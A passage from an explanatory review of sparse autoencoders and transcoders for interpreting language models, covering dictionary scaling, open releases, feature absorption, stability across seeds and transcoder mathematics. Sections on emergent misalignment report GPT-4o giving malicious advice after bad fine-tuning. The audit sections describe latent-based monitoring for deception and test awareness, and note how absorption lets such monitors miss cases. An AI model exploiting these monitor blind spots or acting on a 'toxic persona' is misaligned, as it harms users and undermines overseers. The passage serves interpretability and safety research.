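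| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million |

Anthropic's largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents as its smallest, but it represented concepts only about 12 times as rare, because rarity depended on the number of live latents and many of its latents were dead. If the same is true for GPT-4, OpenAI's dictionary could represent slightly rarer concepts than Anthropic's largest, because it had about 15 million live latents despite being smaller overall.

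The rule implies that a dictionary needs around a billion live latents to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples to learn a feature, the training data must also grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training compute is proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the amount of data, so reaching concepts ten times as rare would take 100 times as much.

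Gao and colleagues measured a slower increase on GPT-4, where the number of tokens needed for training to converge grew as n^0.65 for a dictionary of n latents. At that rate, a dictionary ten times larger would take about 45 times as much compute to train. They pointed out that this trend must eventually break down, because each latent would receive fewer and fewer examples.

Standard scores can hide this need for data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B. Cutting the training data from 500 million to 5 million tokens lowered the share of loss recovered from only 98.9% to 98.4%, and the score for automated labels from 0.866 to 0.852. Rare concepts barely affect such averages, so a dictionary can score well without having latents for them.

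Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in Anthropic's largest dictionary. A reconstruction can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own, because several broader latents can identify it together. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City. The researchers still thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. They estimated that finding them all, across all layers, would take much more computation than training Claude 3 Sonnet.

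The frequency rule has two weaknesses. Counting names in text is imprecise, because a word such as "lead" can refer to something other than the element. The SAE's training data also resembled Claude's, so the experiment cannot distinguish concepts that were rare in the SAE's data from concepts that Claude represented poorly.

### Open dictionaries

Outside researchers could not use Anthropic's dictionaries, because Claude's weights are private. In July 2024 Google released Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues), a set of dictionaries that covers the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models in full and the 27-billion-parameter model in part. Later that year, a group at Fudan University published Llama Scope, a set for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

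Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues provide SAEs with about 16,000 and 256,000 latents for every layer, and with up to 1 million for the residual stream at four depths. The release also includes transcoders and dictionaries that span several layers. Each dictionary also has a version for the chat model, which McDougall and colleagues made by training the base model's dictionary further on the chat model's own replies to users. The project required storing about 110 petabytes of data.

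In 2026 Alibaba released dictionaries for seven of its own models. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of each model, including two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds dictionaries for three Qwen3 chat models and compares them with the other releases:

| Release | Models | Sites | Training text |
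|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Private |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | Residual stream | Private |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAEs | Qwen3 chat models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters | Residual stream, attention, MLP | Public |

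Individual researchers have added dictionaries for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, among other models. Many of these are on Neuronpedia, a website where users can search more than 50 million latents and other directions, inspect the text that activates them and use them to steer models.

Published SAEs differ in how well they reconstruct activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports FVUs between 0.12 and 0.23 on Wikipedia text for three Gemma Scope SAEs at layer 6 of Gemma 2 2B. A Qwen-Scope SAE at layer 7 of Qwen3-8B had an FVU of 1.02, slightly worse than always predicting the average activation. The likely reason is that Alibaba excluded extremely large activations from training, most of them on the first token of a text, while the evaluation included every token. Anyone using the Qwen-Scope SAEs would need to exclude such activations too.

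Alibaba's Qwen team also used its dictionaries to correct faults in its models. One model sometimes switched into Chinese while answering a question in English. The team ranked the latents active on a faulty answer, found a strongly active one for Chinese text and suppressed it, and the answer stayed in English. This result is a single example. The team also added a penalty on language-specific latents during training to discourage the switching.

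### Persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI used an SAE to investigate emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and others gave the effect this name in early 2025, after finding that fine-tuning GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. OpenAI's paper, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), produced the same effect by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects. One model, trained only on bad advice about car maintenance, included robbing a bank among its suggestions when a user asked for ways to make money quickly.

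To find out what had changed inside these models, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on a middle layer of GPT-4o, using text from its original training data. They then searched for the latents responsible:

1. Run GPT-4o on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and measure how much each latent's average activation changes.
2. Select the 1,000 latents whose activation increases most.
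3. Add each latent's direction to the original model's activations, and keep the latents that produce the most misaligned answers without making more than 10% of answers incoherent.
4. Subtract the same directions in the fine-tuned models, and check whether misalignment falls.
5. Read the text that most strongly activates the latents that remain.

Ten latents passed these tests, and several of them represented morally bad characters. The researchers called the most effective one the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read a sample of the high-scoring ones to check the grades.

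The same latent was active in every misaligned model the researchers examined, and they could use it to distinguish those models from aligned ones. In some cases, they could detect a problem from the latent before the problem appeared in the models' answers. Because the researchers picked ten latents out of 1,000 for their steering effects, the measurements probably overstate those effects somewhat. Chance is still unlikely to explain them, since the latents worked on models trained on different subjects.

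Evidence from outside the SAE also supports the idea of a persona. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers, its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona". Further training on 200 harmless examples, which did not require the SAE, removed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

In a follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examines the latents whose activation fell most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Several represented helpful assistants, and steering with them affected how aligned the answers were. Fine-tuning therefore weakened these helpful personas in addition to strengthening others.

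Selecting latents by their change in activation has drawbacks. A latent can change a great deal without affecting the behaviour in question, and the method needs a version of the model from before the fault appeared. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, avoided both problems by estimating each latent's effect on a particular answer:

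δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation, ā is its average over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the model's loss on the answer with respect to a. The score δ estimates how much the loss would rise, making the answer less likely, if the activation's component along d returned to its average. Suppose this component is 2 above average and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit along d. Then g · d is −0.3 and δ is 0.6.

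Measuring this effect directly would take a separate run for each of about 2 million latents, while a single gradient gives an estimate for all of them. The estimate is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant between the two values. Dupre la Tour and Mossing computed δ for a bad answer and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, then averaged the difference over many such pairs. They tested the 100 highest-scoring latents by steering.

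They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information and on another that sometimes inappropriately endorsed users' beliefs. For both, the new method found more latents that could change the behaviour than selection by activation did. The same latent ranked first for both models. It responded to heated political argument and promoted words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable". Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and inappropriate endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other latent they tested.

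Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" latent. It may raise both scores simply by pushing the model towards extreme language in general, so a latent that controls misalignment need not represent misalignment.

### Audits of new models

Anthropic also uses SAEs to examine its models before release. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report published with the model in 2026, lists SAE latents among the tools used to look for misaligned behaviour. To choose which latents to inspect, the auditors used contrasting prompts and looked for groups of latents that responded differently to them.

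In what Anthropic calls answer thrashing, the model works out one answer but keeps writing another. Papirus's video about the system card, *Claude Opus 4.6 is Smarter — and Harder to Monitor*, reports that latents for panic, frustration and anxiety were active during these episodes. This is only a correlation, and the latents might be responding to text that sounds frustrated. Even a successful intervention on them could not settle whether the model feels anything.

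For a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that model's system card, the SAE's latents included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The auditors used gradients to identify the latents that mattered to a particular action, which is stronger evidence of a latent's influence than activation alone. *Section 4b* of the same summary describes an automated system that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training and monitored latents for deception, distress and awareness of being tested. Such monitoring can direct auditors to suspicious transcripts, but it can miss behaviour for which the dictionary has no latent.

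The number of active latents makes this work slow. If 50 latents are active on each token, a reply of 500 tokens produces 25,000 activations to examine, many of them related to punctuation or particular words. In June 2026 Anthropic described a possible solution, turn-averaged SAEs, which are trained on the residual stream averaged over all the tokens in one message from the user or the assistant. The 500-token reply would then have only 50 active latents.

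Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme trained a standard and a turn-averaged SAE on the middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a public collection of chatbot conversations. In one test conversation, the user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain the digit 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The standard SAE's strongest latents concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's strongest latent represented incorrect answers to number puzzles.

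The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the two kinds of SAE on a larger set of messages. Using only the active latents, Sonnet picked the right message out of ten 74% of the time with the turn-averaged SAE and 95% of the time with the standard one. The standard SAE had an advantage because its latents often identify specific words in the message. But when asked which set of latents described a message more completely, Sonnet chose the turn-averaged set 77% of the time.

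The turn-averaged latents also remained useful on messages 150 times longer than the average in training. They seem better suited to finding messages that deserve attention, while a standard SAE can show where in a message something happened. Anthropic presents the results as preliminary. Both tests measure how well the latents describe a message, not whether they influence what the model does.

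## Whether learned features are stable and complete

Each finding about Claude or GPT-4o came from one dictionary, trained once at one size. With a different size or random initialization, Anthropic and OpenAI might have found other latents and given them other labels. If so, part of what researchers seem to learn about a model from a dictionary results from how they trained the dictionary.

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines a model's true, or canonical, units by three properties. The set of units should be unique and complete, and each unit should be atomic, meaning that it does not divide into smaller meaningful parts. SAEs fall short on all three, partly because of the training loss and partly, it seems, because of how models store information.

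### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues saw feature splitting when a wider dictionary replaced one latent for base64 with three narrower ones for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens that begin with a capital L and another for tokens that begin with a lower-case l. Splits like these do little harm, because the narrower latents are easy to find and together cover the original feature.

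Feature absorption is harder to notice. The general latent stays in the dictionary but goes silent on certain inputs, where a more specific latent has taken over its direction. Suppose that the direction (1, 0) represents "starts with S" and (0, 1) represents the word "snake". The activation is then (1, 1) on "snake" and (1, 0) on every other word that starts with S. Two different dictionaries reconstruct both activations perfectly:

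| | "Starts with S" direction | "Snake" direction | Latent values on other S words | Latent values on "snake" | Sum on "snake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the "snake" latent also includes the "starts with S" direction, so the general latent can stay off on "snake". The general latent can do this with an encoder row of (1, −1), which gives 1 on the other S words and 0 on "snake". The L1 penalty on "snake" falls from 2λ to 1.41λ and the reconstruction error is still zero, so absorption lowers the loss.

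Partial absorption also pays. If the "snake" direction contains δ parts of "starts with S" for each part of "snake", the sum on "snake" is

1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily as δ rises from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues prove a similar result for directions whose length is not fixed. A penalty on the number of active latents rewards full absorption too, because the count on "snake" drops from 2 to 1. Replacing L1 therefore does not solve the problem, and they found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including TopK and JumpReLU designs.

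Their clearest real case is a latent at layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It was active on a series of these tokens but not on "short", where a latent for variants of that word was active instead. The direction of the "short" latent had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a linear probe, a classifier trained on the model's activations. That is about a fifth of the general latent's similarity, but the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

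Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short". Ablating the "short" latent affected the answer far more than ablating any other latent. When they removed the "starts with S" component from that latent's direction before ablating it, the ablation no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the fact that "short" starts with S while the latent that appeared to represent "starts with S" was off.

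An inactive latent is thus poor evidence that the information is absent, as Lamsiyah and colleagues also note. An auditor who monitors a latent for deception could miss cases of deception that activate a more specific latent instead.

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption on tokens whose first letter the probe identified correctly. They counted a case when all the latents for that letter were inactive and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe's direction, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low because it omits cases where the general latent is only weakened or several latents share its role. Karvonen and colleagues included both in the SAEBench version of the measure.

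### Nested dictionaries

Absorption costs nothing in reconstruction as long as the specific latent is always available to cover for the general one. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries at once, each contained in the next, so that the smaller ones have to manage without the later latents. For dictionaries of increasing size m₁, m₂, …, mₙ, the loss is

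L = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂ₙ‖² + α · L_aux

where x̂ᵢ is the reconstruction from the first mᵢ latents alone and L_aux is the usual extra term for dead latents. Their main SAEs, for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, had nested dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

Suppose the smallest dictionary includes the "starts with S" latent but not the "snake" latent. On "snake", its squared error is 2 if the "starts with S" latent is inactive and 1 if that latent has a value of 1. Absorption now worsens the smallest dictionary's reconstruction without improving the larger ones'.

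With 40 latents active per token, the measured effect was large:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer than training standard SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues also examined a small model trained on children's stories. A 300-latent SAE had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the female-words latent no longer responded to it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for "Lily" and "Sue" but kept the general one intact.

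Both designs used the same language model and training text, so most of the absorption must come from the way standard SAEs are trained. However, the figures in the table cover only first letters, and a general latent for a more abstract concept might behave differently. The division into general and specific latents also depends partly on the nested sizes researchers choose. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that *Matryoshka* training does not guarantee the same features across training runs or levels of sparsity.

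### Comparing dictionaries of different sizes

A larger dictionary might contain new features or only describe the old ones in more detail. Leask and colleagues distinguish the two cases by adding a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller SAE already had this information and now adds it twice.

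"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents on GPT-2 small. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one, and adding such latents to the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction. One of these latents responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 where this latent was active and 2.70 elsewhere, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the larger SAE. The smaller SAE was therefore missing some features, not just representing the same features in less detail.

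Other latents in the larger SAEs each resembled several smaller-SAE latents, which suggests that they were combinations of them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents can describe every coloured shape with two active at a time, such as "blue" and "square". A larger dictionary can have nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. As with "snake", using one fewer active latent reduces the sparsity penalty, so training favours a "blue square" latent even if the model treats colour and shape separately.

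Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

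This is good evidence that many latents are not atomic, but the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the latents' directions, so part of each latent remained unexplained. Absorption would also produce an Einstein latent that contains the direction for "German", so the result may reflect the training loss more than whether the model has atomic features. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

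Zhang and Wang describe the dilemma as a mismatch between the number of latents and the number of concepts an analyst wants to distinguish. A dictionary with too few latents must omit or mix concepts, while one with too many must duplicate concepts or leave latents unused. The right number depends on the level of detail the analyst wants, which the model's activations do not determine.

### Different random seeds

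Even two dictionaries of the same size can differ. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the random seed that set the initial weights. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder and once using the decoder. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

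Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained from different random seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared only 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. The shared fraction was lower for larger dictionaries and higher after longer training.

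Unshared latents were harder to label on average, but many were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87. The cosine similarity between this latent and its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A single training run therefore misses features that another run would find. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect their common starting point.

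Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on GPT-2. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than 42% partly because the dictionary was smaller and the test looser, since it compared only decoder directions. They also compared designs:

| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Latents in at least 95% of other runs | Latents in at most 5% |
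|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |

The designs that reconstruct activations best learn the least stable features. Paulo and Belrose had also found that L1 SAEs were more stable than TopK SAEs. More training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of TopK latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

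The unstable latents had little effect individually. They were active less often than stable ones and mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones to make up for the difference in how often they were active, but this still harmed reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing the stable ones did.

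Together, though, the unstable latents covered nearly the same subspace in every run. This can happen when several features lie in one plane, because many different sets of directions describe the plane about equally well, so each run can learn different latents that cover the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. The SAEs recovered 80 ordinary features in nearly every run, but latents for 20 features confined to a single plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce unstable latents, but not that it explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

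Testing stability across seeds helps detect latents that reflect nothing the model learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the latents' labels could still score well, but very few latents reappeared across seeds. Stability does not prove that a latent is correct, however, since two SAEs with the same bias can absorb the same features.

### A theory of atomic features

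*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for a definite set of features. It assumes that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a fixed dictionary of M, and that the directions are distinct enough for different sparse combinations to give clearly different activations. It proves that the dictionary is unique in a strong sense if the inputs also cover the possible combinations richly enough. No other dictionary can then describe every activation exactly with fewer than K active directions, and any smaller dictionary must use at least 2K on some inputs.

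A trained SAE has far fewer latents than M, and its reconstructions are only approximate. The theory's main result, the recovery principle, concerns this situation. Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions for all features beyond the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m, with the right sparsity, recovers every feature for which

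pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. For example, if the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i², T(m) is roughly proportional to 1/m. The condition then covers a number of features proportional to √m, so a dictionary 256 times larger is guaranteed to recover only 16 times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more than the theory guarantees.

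Peng and colleagues derive three predictions from this principle:

1. Many latents in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger dictionary trained on the same data.
2. Dictionaries trained on different data should share the features that are common in both.
3. A large enough dictionary should contain general features and their more specific versions at the same time.

Tests of the predictions used TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, mainly for search.

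To test the first prediction, they compared the SAEs with 4,096 latents with SAEs of five larger sizes. About 73% of the directions for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 at all five sizes. To test the second, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Any two of these SAEs shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, the overlap was at most 15% and usually close to zero, so similarity between the collections does not by itself explain the overlap between SAEs.

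The third prediction is the most surprising, because it implies that a general latent lost through splitting should return in a larger dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested it on word prefixes, places and biological species, and recovery at every level of detail was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For the Gemini model, the latent that best matched "starts with a" was active on these shares of words:

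| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The middle-sized dictionary had separate latents for the three longer prefixes, each with some of the "a" direction mixed in. The largest had both the general latent and the specific ones. But the larger SAEs also had a higher L0, with up to 128 latents active at once compared with 32 in the smaller ones. When the smaller SAEs were allowed 128 too, the dip disappeared. Too low an L0 may therefore cause much of the splitting that researchers had attributed to dictionary size.

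This result differs from the proof that absorption lowers the loss because the two rest on different assumptions. The theory limits the number of active latents to K and doesn't reward using fewer, whereas an L1 penalty always rewards a smaller sum of activations. The theory also allows a specific feature to be stronger than the general one. Suppose the activation on "snake" is 0.5 in the "starts with S" direction and 1 in the "snake" direction. A "snake" latent with equal parts of both directions would supply 0.5 too much of "starts with S", and the general latent can't correct this because its value can't be negative. Absorption then makes the reconstruction worse. It is unknown how often real features behave like this. In Gemma 2 2B, the wider dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested had more absorption.

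The theory is also consistent with the low agreement across seeds, because it only guarantees the recovery of common features, and most features in a large dictionary are rare. However, frequency does not fully explain which latents are shared. Paulo and Belrose found that all nine SAEs shared the most frequently active latents, but many unshared latents were active more often than the average shared one.

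These tests give some evidence that SAE features are not arbitrary, but they do not show that a model computes with them. Matches between SAEs trained in the same way could still reflect a shared bias. The two embedding models also shared only about 11,000 of 131,072 latents, at a correlation threshold of 0.7. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory on the residual stream next. Until someone does, it is unclear whether the results carry over to models that generate text.

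### Features with more than one dimension

Absorption can occur even when every true feature is a single direction, so a better loss can reduce it. But if a model stores a feature in some other form, a list of separate directions won't describe it properly, whatever the loss.

The best-known example is the days of the week. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) used SAEs to search for features that need several dimensions and found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days in one circle and the months in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calculations such as finding which day comes a given number of days after another.

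If the days of the week lie on a circle, each is about 51 degrees from the next, and adding days is a rotation. Adding three days to Friday, for example, rotates it three steps to Monday. An SAE can reconstruct all seven points with one latent per day, but the list of latents doesn't show that Tuesday follows Monday or that the model adds by rotating. The SAE could also use four latents, for the positive and negative directions of two axes. Both dictionaries reconstruct the days perfectly, so the sparsity setting or the random seed, rather than the model, would determine which one the SAE learns.

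Peng and colleagues reply that curved patterns are compatible with single-direction features. Features with unrelated directions can trace a curve if they tend to be active together, and in their experiments small groups of SAE latents reproduced curves for dates and colours. A curved pattern alone is weak evidence against the single-direction theory. The calculations with days and months are stronger evidence, because the model uses the circle as a whole to do them.

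Researchers are still investigating whether the weekday circle is continuous, meaning that positions between one day and the next are meaningful. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tests this on 49,678 passages of web text that end in a weekday. It replaces the last word with each of the seven days and keeps the rest of the passage fixed, which separates movement around the circle from shifts caused by the context. If context accounts for the points between days, representing the weekdays as seven separate directions loses less information than the circle suggests.

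### Structure in the reconstruction error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of an SAE's reconstruction error vector and more than 90% of its length. The passages that larger SAEs reconstructed poorly were also mostly the same ones that smaller SAEs did, which suggests that adding latents does not address the main cause of the error.

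The linear test cannot distinguish predictable error caused by the SAE from predictable error caused by the model. If an SAE made every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the activation, and a linear function could predict all of it. That would be a bias of the SAE, like the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty. But if the model stored some information in a form that is always present rather than sparse, an SAE would leave it out, and this error could be predictable too.

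Engels and colleagues think that the part of the error that a linear function cannot predict may differ in kind from the rest. Replacing the encoder with a slower search for the best latent values on each input reduced this part only very slightly, so a weak encoder is unlikely to be its main cause. Predictions from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers reduced it more, so those SAEs have already captured some of the information that an SAE at a later layer misses.

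## Transcoders: predicting a layer's output from its input

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it. Suppose an SAE on an MLP layer's output has a latent for surnames, and a researcher wants to know what activates it. Editing the layer's input in one passage might show that an input latent for Polish surnames matters in that passage. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) point out that this kind of experiment doesn't show how the layer behaves in general. English surnames might have the same effect, and a Polish surname might have no effect in another passage.

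The difficulty comes from the neurons inside the MLP layer. An SAE latent is usually a mixture of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and even a single neuron can make the effect of one latent depend on another. For example, suppose a neuron computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the values of two latents. Raising a from 0 to 1 has no effect when b is 0, but raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1 when b is 1. The strength of the connection therefore varies with the input, and an average over many inputs may not be accurate for either case.

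A transcoder avoids the neurons by replacing the whole layer with a wider one in which only a few units are active on any token.

### Three early versions

In its January 2024 research notes, Anthropic described the idea as predicting future activations. Instead of rebuilding the activations at one place, a sparse network takes activations from one place in the model and predicts those at a later place. Anthropic was trying three versions:

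- from the inputs to the MLP neurons' nonlinear function to its outputs;
- from the residual stream before the MLP layer to the layer's output;
- from the residual stream before the attention layer to that layer's output, using a wide attention block with a sparsity penalty.

Both MLP versions produced interpretable latents, but Anthropic could not yet tell whether these were better or worse than an SAE's. Their main advantage was making it much easier to trace a computation from one layer to the next.

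"Transcoder" now usually means the version that predicts the MLP layer's output from the residual stream. Unlike the version that predicts neuron activations, it does not describe the layer in terms of neurons at all. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda credit the idea both to Anthropic and to a code library that Sam Marks and others released in 2023, but neither group had explored it in detail.

Anthropic made less progress on the attention version, which was at a very early stage, and did not know how best to make the attention block sparse. Other researchers later built a gated attention block with a similar purpose, but most work with transcoders takes the model's attention patterns as given. Gemma Scope 2, for example, has transcoders for MLP layers but only SAEs for attention outputs.

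### Formula and training

A transcoder has the same form as a basic SAE, except that x is now the input to the MLP layer:

z(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z(x) + b_dec

L = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The loss compares the transcoder's output with the MLP layer's output instead of with x. Latent i again has an encoder direction eᵢ (its row of W_enc) and a decoder direction dᵢ. In an SAE, these directions tend to be similar because the latent detects something in the activation and then rebuilds it. A transcoder latent can detect one thing and write another. For example, it could detect a mention of the Eiffel Tower and add the direction for Paris.

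This formula also describes an ordinary MLP layer with very many neurons and a penalty that keeps most of them inactive. Later transcoders replace the L1 penalty with TopK or JumpReLU, as SAEs do. Researchers evaluate transcoders with the same measures as SAEs: L0, reconstruction error, and the rise in the model's loss when the transcoder replaces the MLP layer.

### How one latent contributes to another

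Because the residual stream is a running sum, replacing the earlier MLP layers with transcoders makes their decoder directions part of the input x′ to a later layer:

x′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + (everything else)

where "everything else" includes the attention outputs, the biases and the token's starting vector. Latent j in the later layer's transcoder takes the dot product of x′ with its encoder direction eⱼ, then adds a bias and applies a ReLU. The dot product with a sum equals the sum of the dot products:

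eⱼ · x′ = z₁(d₁ · eⱼ) + z₂(d₂ · eⱼ) + … + eⱼ · (everything else)

The direct contribution of latent i to latent j is therefore

zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

The value zᵢ depends on the input, but the dot product dᵢ · eⱼ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it without running the model.

In this example, a later latent for surnames has the encoder direction (2, 1) and a bias of −1. In the residual stream, only three latents from an earlier layer contribute to it. Each cell for a passage gives the earlier latent's value and then its contribution.

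| Earlier latent | Decoder direction | Fixed connection | Passage 1 | Passage 2 | Passage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish surnames | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 1.5 → 3.0 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2.0 |
| English surnames | (0.8, 0.6) | 2.2 | 0 → 0 | 1 → 2.2 | 0 → 0 |
| Street names | (−0.8, 0.6) | −1.0 | 0.5 → −0.5 | 0 → 0 | 1 → −1.0 |
| Sum of contributions | | | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Later latent's value | | | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |

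An experiment on passage 1 alone would show only that the Polish surname affects the later latent. The fixed connections also show that English surnames activate it at least as strongly and that street names suppress it. In passage 3, the Polish surname alone would give the later latent a value of 1, but the street name keeps it at 0.

Normalisation complicates this calculation. Transformers rescale the residual stream before each MLP layer, and transcoders usually take the rescaled vector as their input. McDougall and colleagues do this for Gemma 3, and so does the set of transcoders for Alibaba's Qwen3 models that *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses. In Gemma, the rescaling divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, r, so each contribution becomes

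zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ) / r

If r is 2 in passage 1, the sum of contributions falls from 2.5 to 1.25, and the later latent's value falls from 1.5 to 0.25. All contributions on a token shrink by the same factor, so their ranking does not change. But r depends on the whole residual stream, including the latents whose contributions the researcher is trying to separate. Researchers usually measure r on the input and treat it as a constant. This makes the calculation linear again, but a large edit to a latent would also change r.

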